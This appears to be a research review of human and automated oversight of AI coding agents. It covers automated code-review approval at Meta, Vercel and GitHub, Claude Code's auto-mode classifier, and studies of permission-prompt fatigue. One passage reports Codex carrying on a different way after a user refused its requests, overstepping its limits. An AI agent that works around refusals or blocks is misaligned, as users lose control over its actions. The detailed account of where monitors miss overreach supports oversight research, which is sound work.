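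Xu and colleagues found that human-written changes merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, an open change that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged than one it hadn't. Copilot may have caught problems early and left people with less to discuss, or people may have relied on it and looked less closely. The study has no count of faults that could show which explanation is right. Changes from bots were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them, but this is weak evidence about agents' code because most of these bots follow fixed rules and AI agents wrote only 1.7% of the pull requests.

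People don't seem to follow automated reviewers blindly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. About 85% of conversations started by an AI agent ended after the agent's first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the edits that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested.

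This makes widespread commission errors less likely in these projects, since people can't follow bad suggestions that they don't adopt. It isn't evidence against omission errors, because a developer can ignore a comment without checking it, and her response to the comments doesn't show whether she read the lines the agent didn't comment on, which are the closest thing here to code labeled "safe".

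Zhong and colleagues also found that people exchanged 11.8% more comments when reviewing agents' code than human-written code. Some of those comments were about managing the agent. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to put part of its work in a separate pull request, and the reviewer had to ask where it was before learning that the agent couldn't create one. When agents reviewed agent-written code, the code was their own 94% of the time. If the same is true of the agent-only reviews that Duma and colleagues counted, many of those reviews were not independent.

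### What reviewers report

*Level Up!* reports on interviews with 24 people at a large multinational software company, followed by a survey of developers there in the summer of 2026 that received 2,590 responses. Only about 9% of the people emailed responded, so those with strong views may be over-represented. Each question went to only some of the respondents.

Among those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to do, while 19% said this happened less often. Of those asked about using AI for reviews, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. This is the most direct sign of overreliance in any of these studies, but it is self-reported. Participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment misjudged how thoroughly they had read, and these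 developers' worries could likewise overstate or understate the problem.

At the same time, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. Both answers can be right. In the earlier calculation, the pair did better than the reviewer alone but worse than it could have.

Using AI for reviews didn't seem to help people keep up with the volume. People who used it found keeping up slightly harder than people who didn't, though this may be because the busiest people were the most likely to start using it.

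The drop in comments on GitHub may have a more innocent explanation. About 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose. A reviewer who objects to the whole approach may leave fewer comments on individual lines than one who corrects small mistakes, and her review may be more useful. But this shift leaves the small mistakes to the tools, and 54% of respondents said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. A reviewer who looked only at the overall design could easily miss the session fault in the login change.

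The interviews also suggest why reviewers might welcome a "low risk" label. Reviewers used to check changes less closely when they came from colleagues whose code usually worked. One interviewee said that a colleague's track record no longer helps, because nobody knows how closely the colleague has looked at what the AI wrote, so every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Reviewers could easily come to rely on a label, instead of the colleague's reputation, to decide how closely to check a change.

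An AI review can also make people warier. Another interviewee said that people see one and think "oh, okay, no human reviewed it". They may take the AI's comments less seriously, but they at least know that nobody else has looked.

The developers had found ways to deal with most of their problems with AI reviews, but they offered no remedy for relying on the tools too much. They ran several passes to catch more faults, gave the tools instructions specific to their team, and asked for shorter comments.

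## Meta's RADAR and the step from advice to automatic approval

If people barely read the changes that a tool rates as safe, an organisation could stop asking them to. Meta has done this for part of its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and lands (merges) some changes with no human review. Like Claude Code's classifier, RADAR replaces a person's decision instead of informing it.

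Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the number of significant lines of code per human-landed change rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the increase to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, developers were producing about three times as much code as a year earlier. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review, and reviewers were getting to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

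### From code freezes to automatic approval

RADAR relies on the Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage. Meta first used this kind of score during code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it restricts changes to keep its services stable. Before that, experts listed the parts of the code they considered risky.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts' lists with a statistical model on past data. The lists would have held up 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages. The model would have caught 60.8% of outages while holding up the same number of changes. When Meta used the model over a winter holiday period, the model held up 16% of changes. Meta landed 42% more changes and had 52% fewer outages than in the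 previous year, though other things may also have changed between the two winters.

Meta later replaced the statistical model with a language model trained on past changes, and found more uses for the score. By August 2025, Meta counted 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing reviewers and deciding which tests to run (Meta, 2025). *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the score is high, developers see a warning, the reasons for it and suggestions such as writing a better test plan or adding a second reviewer.

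Adams and colleagues describe RADAR as a shift from using risk models to inform reviewers to using them to act, although a high score could already stop a change from landing during a freeze. With RADAR, a low score can also help a change skip human review. This makes the score's mistakes more dangerous, because a faulty change wrongly scored as low risk may go unread, whereas a wrongly high score mostly wastes a developer's time.

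Other companies have kept such scores advisory. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* describes a score at Amazon's Prime Video that is meant to flag risky changes for human review, and engineers still make the final decision.

### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first checks who or what wrote the change, because the requirements differ. It expresses risk thresholds as percentiles, so P20 means that only the 20% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. These are the usual thresholds, though each organisation within Meta can set its own:

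| Source of the change | Risk threshold | Does a language model review each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rewrite | None | No |
| Program that rewrites code with AI | P20 | Yes |
| Meta's coding agent, trusted instructions | P50 | Yes |
| Meta's coding agent, other instructions | P20 | Yes |
| A person | P5 | Yes |

Fixed rewrites skip the individual checks because Meta vets each rewrite in advance. The coding agent works from standard sets of instructions called runbooks. Over the previous 60 days, each runbook must have had no incidents, few rejections by reviewers and few reverts (changes undone after they land). Each also has a daily limit of up to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that affect sensitive code.

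A person's change qualifies only if the author has a suitable role and is linked to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when something breaks. The change must be finished, and nobody can have rejected it. Changes to open-source code or to code subject to US financial-reporting law don't qualify, whoever wrote them.

If the risk score is low enough, a language model reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code, fixing formatting, adding tests or restructuring code without changing its behaviour. It also looks for warning signs, including bugs, major structural changes and security flaws such as ways around a login. To approve the change, the model must put every part of it in a safe category, find no warning signs and give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Otherwise the change goes to a human reviewer.

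The login change from the introduction should fail this step, because it alters how logins work. It could still get through if its risk score was low and the model misclassified it as harmless restructuring.

The change then goes through final checks based on fixed rules, which Adams and colleagues call deterministic validation. If it came from a program or agent, it then waits for a set period before landing. A person can reject it during that time, but nobody has to look at it, and the paper doesn't measure how often anyone does.

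Changes written by people can get two levels of clearance. If a change passes RADAR Verification, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that also meets stricter criteria gets RADAR Approval and needs no later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

Reviewing a change after it lands can limit the damage from a fault. But by then the reviewer knows the change has passed every automated check and is already in use, which may reassure her more than a "low risk" label would.

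### One fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. It reviewed up to 25,000 a day. The changes it landed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", although a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%.

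According to Liu and colleagues, about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. If changes outside RADAR caused incidents at that rate, the 535,290 changes RADAR reviewed caused about 20 incidents, while the same number of changes outside RADAR would have caused about 1,070.

This is a good safety record, but it doesn't show that automated review is as good as human review. RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

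Meta's tests of the risk score show how large this selection effect can be. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several models on past changes. With the best one, the riskier half of changes accounted for about 89% of incidents. The safer half therefore had about one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate, even without RADAR. RADAR's other requirements, such as a clean 60-day record and only safe kinds of change, should widen the gap. Selection may also explain why the incident ratio is so much better than the revert ratio, since Meta trained the score to predict incidents.

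The ratios may also look better than they should because they count every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't land. If all the incidents and reverts came from landed changes, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. RADAR's landed changes would then have about one thirtieth the incident rate of other landed changes and just over half the revert rate.

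Adams and colleagues do offer one piece of evidence about what human reviewers would have done. Experts examined all the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the footnote reporting this is too brief to be certain. This is encouraging, but the experts judged perhaps 20 cases after the fact, and the footnote doesn't cover reverts.

### A comparison with human review

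Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has published a more direct comparison. In one of its largest codebases, a language model labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes no longer need human review. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, report that 671 low-risk changes skipped review and none were reverted. Of another 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, two (0.39%) were reverted.

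Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. But code authors could decide whether to ask for a review, and may have asked when they were less sure of their code. The numbers are also small, so the 95% interval for the reviewed changes runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%, and the true rate for the unreviewed ones could be as high as 0.6%.

Vercel's figures also illustrate the selection problem at Meta. Even when people reviewed them, low-risk changes were reverted at less than a quarter of the usual 1.7% rate in Vercel's codebase. RADAR's revert ratio of one third could likewise come entirely from the choice of changes, though two reverts are very few to judge by.

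In a better test, researchers would take changes that RADAR was ready to approve and randomly send half to a human reviewer first. They would then compare incidents, reverts and later bug fixes in the two groups. The reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR had approved the changes, because knowing could make them less careful, which would make human review look less useful than it is. Adding a third group whose reviewers did know would also test how a "safe" label affects human review.

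Meta could run a trial like this. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned changes to different review processes, using each change's ID number, and list other risk levels as future work. But incidents would be too rare to be the main measure. If RADAR's changes cause 4 incidents per 100,000, each group would need about 1.2 million changes for an 80% chance of detecting that human review halves the rate.

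Reverts are more practical. If RADAR's revert rate is a third of Vercel's 1.7%, about 8,300 changes per group would be enough to detect a halving. Paraspatki's trial had almost that many. But reverts are an imperfect measure because people sometimes undo a sound change as a precaution and may take a long time to notice a faulty one.

Meta could also learn from its existing records by comparing changes that narrowly met a risk threshold with changes that narrowly missed it but would have passed every other check. The two groups should carry almost the same risk, but only the changes that missed the threshold went to a human reviewer.

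### The case for removing the reviewer

Phamous and colleagues argue that mandatory review at Vercel was already "theater". Before the new system, people approved over half of all changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes.

Review may still be useful despite both figures. A reviewer may read a sound change carefully and have no comments, and the Mozilla figure leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught before approving a change. An author may also take more care when she knows a colleague will read her code.

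Still, if reviewers rely heavily on a "safe" label, letting changes with that label skip human review may let few additional faults through. In the earlier calculation, the invented reviewer and the checker together missed 21.9% of faults, which rose to 25.3% if she left the "safe" changes unread. If she used the time saved to review flagged changes more carefully, and missed under 5.9% of the faults in them instead of 10%, the two would miss fewer faults overall than when she read every change.

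The gain therefore depends on how reviewers use the time they save. With the best model that Abreu and colleagues tested, people could stop reviewing the half of changes it rated safer and still review 89% of the changes that cause incidents. At Vercel, reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of high-risk changes whose reviews included security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

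These are before-and-after figures, and Vercel's agent also posted its reasons for each change's risk rating, which may have prompted some of the security comments. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with hardly any review stayed about the same, at 12%. In Paraspatki's trial, reading time rose only 1% when Meta added a reviewer to risky changes, so more reviewing capacity may not improve reviews by itself.

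Automatic approval also leaves a less misleading record than a human approval based mainly on a label, because it shows that nobody had to read the change.

Labels may have affected reviewers at Vercel. People still reviewed 43% of low-risk changes voluntarily, and 70% of those reviews had no comments, compared with just over half of all reviews under the old system. The label may have made reviewers less careful, or low-risk changes may need fewer comments. Vercel showed the labels for a while before it stopped requiring reviews, so it could have checked whether comments on low-risk changes became rarer once the labels appeared, but the article doesn't include that comparison.

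### The case against

Houck argues that code review, besides finding faults, spreads knowledge of the code, builds shared ownership and teaches junior engineers how experienced developers think. He quotes a developer who doesn't want AI "to just act as a red-light / green-light" and thinks people should still review the code.

Adams and colleagues accept that automated review could reduce this exchange of knowledge. They concluded from a network analysis that the trade-off is currently favourable because RADAR's changes differ from those that people usually review. That seems plausible, since a colleague learns little from reading a formatting fix. Adams and colleagues add that the balance may shift as RADAR handles more kinds of change.

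Meta has already loosened RADAR's thresholds, moving one from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable, but they give only combined revert and incident ratios for all 535,000 changes, so readers can't compare the periods before and after the move. One organisation within Meta has set the threshold for changes by programs and agents so loosely that the risk score has effectively no influence, and it relies on the language model's review instead.

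Comparing RADAR's changes with all others is also a poor way to monitor it as it expands. Suppose that 50,000 low-risk changes cause 10 incidents and 50,000 riskier ones cause 190. If RADAR handles 10,000 typical low-risk changes, their incident rate is one eleventh of the rate for everything else. If it handles all 50,000, the ratio falls to one nineteenth, although the same changes cause the same incidents. RADAR appears safer because the comparison group now contains only the riskier changes. Incidents per landed change would be a better measure, because it doesn't depend on which changes are left for people to review.

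Even that number includes only the faults that somebody notices. Meta can pause automation for a source of changes that causes an incident, but the session fault in the login change might go unnoticed for months. Adams and colleagues don't describe any human review of a random sample of approved changes, which would give an estimate of how many faults RADAR misses. The reviews after landing could supply part of this estimate, but the paper doesn't report what they found. They also can't help with changes that got RADAR Approval, because nobody has to review those.

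Vercel's classifier shows why a sample would be useful. It labels 92% of security-related changes as high risk, so the other 8% could go through without human review. Vercel also requires human review for some protected files, which should catch part of that 8%. But a low revert rate can't show how many security flaws remain in the rest.

### Copilot's approval on GitHub

Meta, Vercel and the customer-service software company Intercom built their own systems. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the company's pull requests are approved automatically, with no human reviewer. Other teams can now do something similar by changing a setting in GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announces an option to count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a project requires before merging.

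The option is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or for particular projects, and limit it to certain files. If someone adds new code after Copilot has approved a change, the approval lapses, as a person's would. In a project that requires only one approval, Copilot's could be enough to merge a change that nobody has read, unless another rule requires a human reviewer. If the project requires two approvals, only one person might review the change, and that person may see that Copilot has already approved it.

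The same update added an advisory label to every Copilot review, giving Copilot's assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count towards merging on its own. If a team leaves automatic approval off, its reviewers can still see the assessment before they read the code. GitHub describes several settings for controlling the approvals, but none for hiding the assessment.

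## Permission prompts and the automatic classifier in Claude Code

An agent runs commands while it works, so it can do damage before anyone reviews its pull request. A command may delete files, change a shared database or send data outside the company. Permission prompts let a person stop such an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the user has to approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In auto mode, the classifier decides most of these requests instead.

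Neither mode shows the user a "safe" label. But Anthropic has tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands, so it is possible to work out how many of the classifier's misses a person would catch.

### Why prompts multiply

One session can involve hundreds of commands, and a cautious tool asks the user to approve many that turn out to be harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a command's effects are hard to predict from its text, because many different commands can delete a file and the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on its settings. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that gives the agent access to only certain files. But legitimate commands can fail there, and the tool then asks the user whether to run them again outside it.

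The researchers analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A screen that showed the consequences would help users judge such prompts, but it wouldn't help users who had turned prompts off. The reports describe failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

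### What people do with the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look at plans more carefully.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 1% were dangerous. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a plan gives the user much more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a different design.

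Stronger evidence comes from what users do to avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Without an automatic check, then, many users would have no check.

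*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners about these decisions and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default; some chose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said they read nothing when they had only three hours left to deliver something.

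Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. Their participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### How the classifier decides

Many actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without asking, and do anything the user's narrow rules permit. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode does not apply rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the most dangerous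 commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two steps. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it then takes longer to reason about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

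The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the engineers tried including both the explanations and the output, the classifier got worse at recognising overreach. Users can see the agent's explanations, which may sway them too.

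When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session.

A blocked agent can cause problems by looking for another approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Claude Code's agent has instructions not to work around a block, but it may not follow them.

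### The March 2026 tests

The 17% and 0.4% error rates in the earlier calculation come from Anthropic's tests on its own employees' sessions. Anthropic also tested the classifier on synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere, and measured the classifier's first step separately.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
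|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through about nine of the 52 overreaching actions instead of three or four. The classifier's sensitivity (d′) rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, but its criterion also rises, from about −0.1 to 0.8, which means it requires stronger evidence before it blocks an action.

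In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Sometimes it counted the user's approval of a similar earlier action as consent, even though the user may have approved that action without reading the prompt.

A person should be good at catching this kind of mistake because she knows what she meant. Some of the 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action, so people may have caught some actions that the classifier missed. But the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often people miss overreach.

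Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned permission prompts off, but arguably a step back for people who carefully checked every action. The company advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

### One dangerous command each

The study that Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how many people check that carefully. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

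The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

This is better evidence of approval fatigue than the GitHub data on repeat reviewers, because the right answer was known. Improvements in the agent can't explain why people approved a clearly dangerous command. However, each tester saw only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the vendor randomized the dangerous command's position, some of those who saw it late may have been careless from the start.

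The study also has no published figures for how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do in general, their d′ was about 0.9 early on and fell to 0.2 after 50 prompts, which is close to guessing. If they also rejected fewer harmless prompts as the session went on, more of the decline would be due to a shift in their criterion. But reading a clearly dangerous command should have been enough for a tester to reject it, so many testers had probably stopped reading the prompts.

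The result fits poorly with how practitioners say they review requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. The survey respondents were not the people behind this result, but users have to read a prompt to notice that it needs more care.

### What a person would add to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

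| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the 89.0% that the classifier caught alone.

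If the testers' decisions had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. If the 1,053 cases were independent, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the testers and the classifier probably tend to miss some of the same kinds of cases. But the cases may not be independent. If the vendor used only a few different commands, a single hard-to-recognise command could account for many of the misses by both the testers and the classifier.

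People like these would add little protection by reviewing the actions that the classifier allows. At the 1% prevalence from the earlier examples, 10,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones, and the classifier would allow 11 of them. A person who reviewed every allowed action would answer about 17,000 prompts for each additional dangerous action they stopped. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the testers' performance had already dropped sharply after 50 prompts.

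Auto mode's fallback to the user doesn't help with these misses either, because it happens only after the classifier has blocked something. It could even undo some of the classifier's correct blocks. If Claude Code had asked the testers to confirm every block and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have let through 800 of the 937 blocked commands. They would probably have been more careful, though, because a request that follows a block is a warning. Such requests should also be fairly rare, since only about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included any block.

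These results don't show that a "safe" label makes people complacent, because the testers never saw the classifier's verdict. Inattention, shared blind spots or chance led them to miss most of the commands it allowed. Labels could do only limited harm to reviewers this inattentive. If "safe" labels had led the testers to approve everything the classifier allowed, they would have missed six more commands. "Dangerous" labels would have more than made up for that if they had led the testers to stop seven of the 800 commands that only the classifier blocked. "Safe" labels could do more harm to careful reviewers, who would otherwise catch more of the commands that the classifier wrongly allows.

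### How far the results apply

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the study. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to protect the files. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Real users may therefore do better than 13.6%, but they approve nearly everything, so there is little reason to expect a huge improvement.

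The classifier's lead over people is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. The finding that people add almost nothing to the classifier is less certain, because the testers were judging clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's misses in March were mostly about what the user had agreed to. A developer working on her own project knows which database is live and what she asked for. If such developers caught half of the dangerous commands the classifier allowed, developers and the classifier together would stop 94.5% of them all.

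Anthropic's comparison of real sessions doesn't settle this. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

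These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

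### Whether fewer prompts bring better attention

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives little support to one argument for automatic approval, that people will look more carefully if they get fewer prompts. In the group with automatic approval, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to judge, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. People in that group blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who judged all 18 actions. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the filter made people stricter.

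Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment couldn't show much reduction in it. It does show that people can catch far more than 13.6%. Overreach was common in this study, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers were shown commands instead, with one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

Turan (2026) uses a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to explore how many actions a program should send to a person for review. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches a fixed capacity. With each further review, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A language model rates the risk of 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, and the simulation varies how many go to the reviewer.

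| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, sending every action to a human reviewer is less safe than sending about two thirds, because the extra prompts tire the reviewer, who then misses dangerous actions she would otherwise have caught. Turan emphasises that this is a modelling result. It follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the study had no human participants. Dangerous actions are also far more common in the simulation than in ordinary work.

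The testers' results suggest a much less favourable curve. If the reviewer caught 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, she would stop about eight of the 83 dangerous actions when reviewing all 125 actions in random order. If a perfect filter sent her only 50 actions, all of them dangerous, she would stop eight or nine. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps little if the reviewer pays little attention from the start.

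### Codex Auto-review and later changes

OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that judges requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer, not the limits of the sandbox.

In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. Auto-review approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of those rejections and stops to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720 requests.

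Auto-review rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. That can't be compared directly with the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's classifier, which comes from real cases. To test for needless rejections, Trębacz and colleagues checked how often Auto-review accepted requests that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1%. But they built Auto-review partly because of reviewer fatigue, and if users sometimes approve requests without reading them, some of the other 0.9% may be correct rejections. These figures describe an older version of Auto-review, since OpenAI released a new one shortly before Anthropic's August article.

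The March figures for Claude Code are also out of date. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether code is about to be sent somewhere public or private, and designed it never to approve sending private data outside the user's environment. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, checked the system before and after some of these improvements. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic cases fell from 12% to 7%.

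Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* by the developer timwei (2026), an update on 25 September extended this to every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists a few exceptions that still start in Manual mode, including non-interactive runs and a configuration for work covered by US health-privacy law.

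Some actions still require the user's approval in auto mode, such as deleting certain critical folders or using a tool she has specifically asked to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Neither company seems to have published how carefully people answer the few requests that reach them.

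## Showing the verdict only after the reviewer has decided

If a team still wants people to review changes, it can hide the "safe" label until they have decided, so that the label can't affect how they read. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists read every mammogram before anyone looked at the AI's score. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code, where reviewers would inspect a change themselves and then use the automated review as a further check. They didn't test the idea, and they warn that it won't save time, though it could help people find more problems.

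### The procedure for a pull request

For the login change, the procedure would work like this:

1. The checker runs when the agent submits the change, and the system stores the verdict where the reviewer can't see it.
2. The reviewer reads the change and records a decision to approve it or hold it back, with her reasons.
3. The system shows her the verdict.
4. If she and the checker disagree, the change gets a second look.
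5. The system logs her first decision, the verdict and the final decision, so every change of mind is on record.

Because the reviewer sees the checker's label only after she has decided, a "low risk" label can't lead her to skip the session code. If the checker flags the session fault and she has missed it, she can go back and look for it.

The log of first decisions shows how often reviewers who haven't seen a "safe" label miss faults in the change it covers, at least for faults that come to light later. Ordinary review records can't show whether reviewers missed such faults because of the label or because the faults were hard to find.

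A reviewer can guess a hidden verdict if the queue puts risky changes first or if risky changes get two reviewers. Tufano and colleagues mention that automated reviews could also go to the author before anyone else sees the code. That would get many faults fixed early, but the reviewer would then know that every change she received had already been through the checker, which would act somewhat like a "safe" label.

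### What it could do to the miss rate

In the earlier illustration, the reviewer alone missed 40% of faults, the checker missed 17%, and the two together missed 21.9% when the label was visible. Suppose that she now decides first. When the checker flags a fault that she missed, she takes a second look and misses it again 10% of the time. Together they miss

0.4 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.83 × 0.1 = 10.1%

The first term covers the faults that both miss, and the second covers those that the checker flags and she misses twice. The result is less than half of 21.9%. It is also lower than the 15.1% that the pair would miss if a visible label didn't change how closely she checked "safe" changes, because she now gets two chances to find each flagged fault.

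The calculation assumes that her errors are independent of the checker's, and that a fault she missed once is no harder to see the second time. Both assumptions are optimistic. As before, she might miss 60% of the faults that the checker misses, instead of 40%. The flagged faults that she would overlook even with a visible flag are probably among the ones she misses in her first reading, in which case she still misses 10% of all flagged faults.

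| Faults missed by the pair | She misses 10% of flagged faults on the second look | She still misses 10% of all flagged faults |
|---|---|---|
| She misses 40% of the faults that get past the checker | 10.1% | 15.1% |
| She misses 60% of them | 13.2% | 18.5% |

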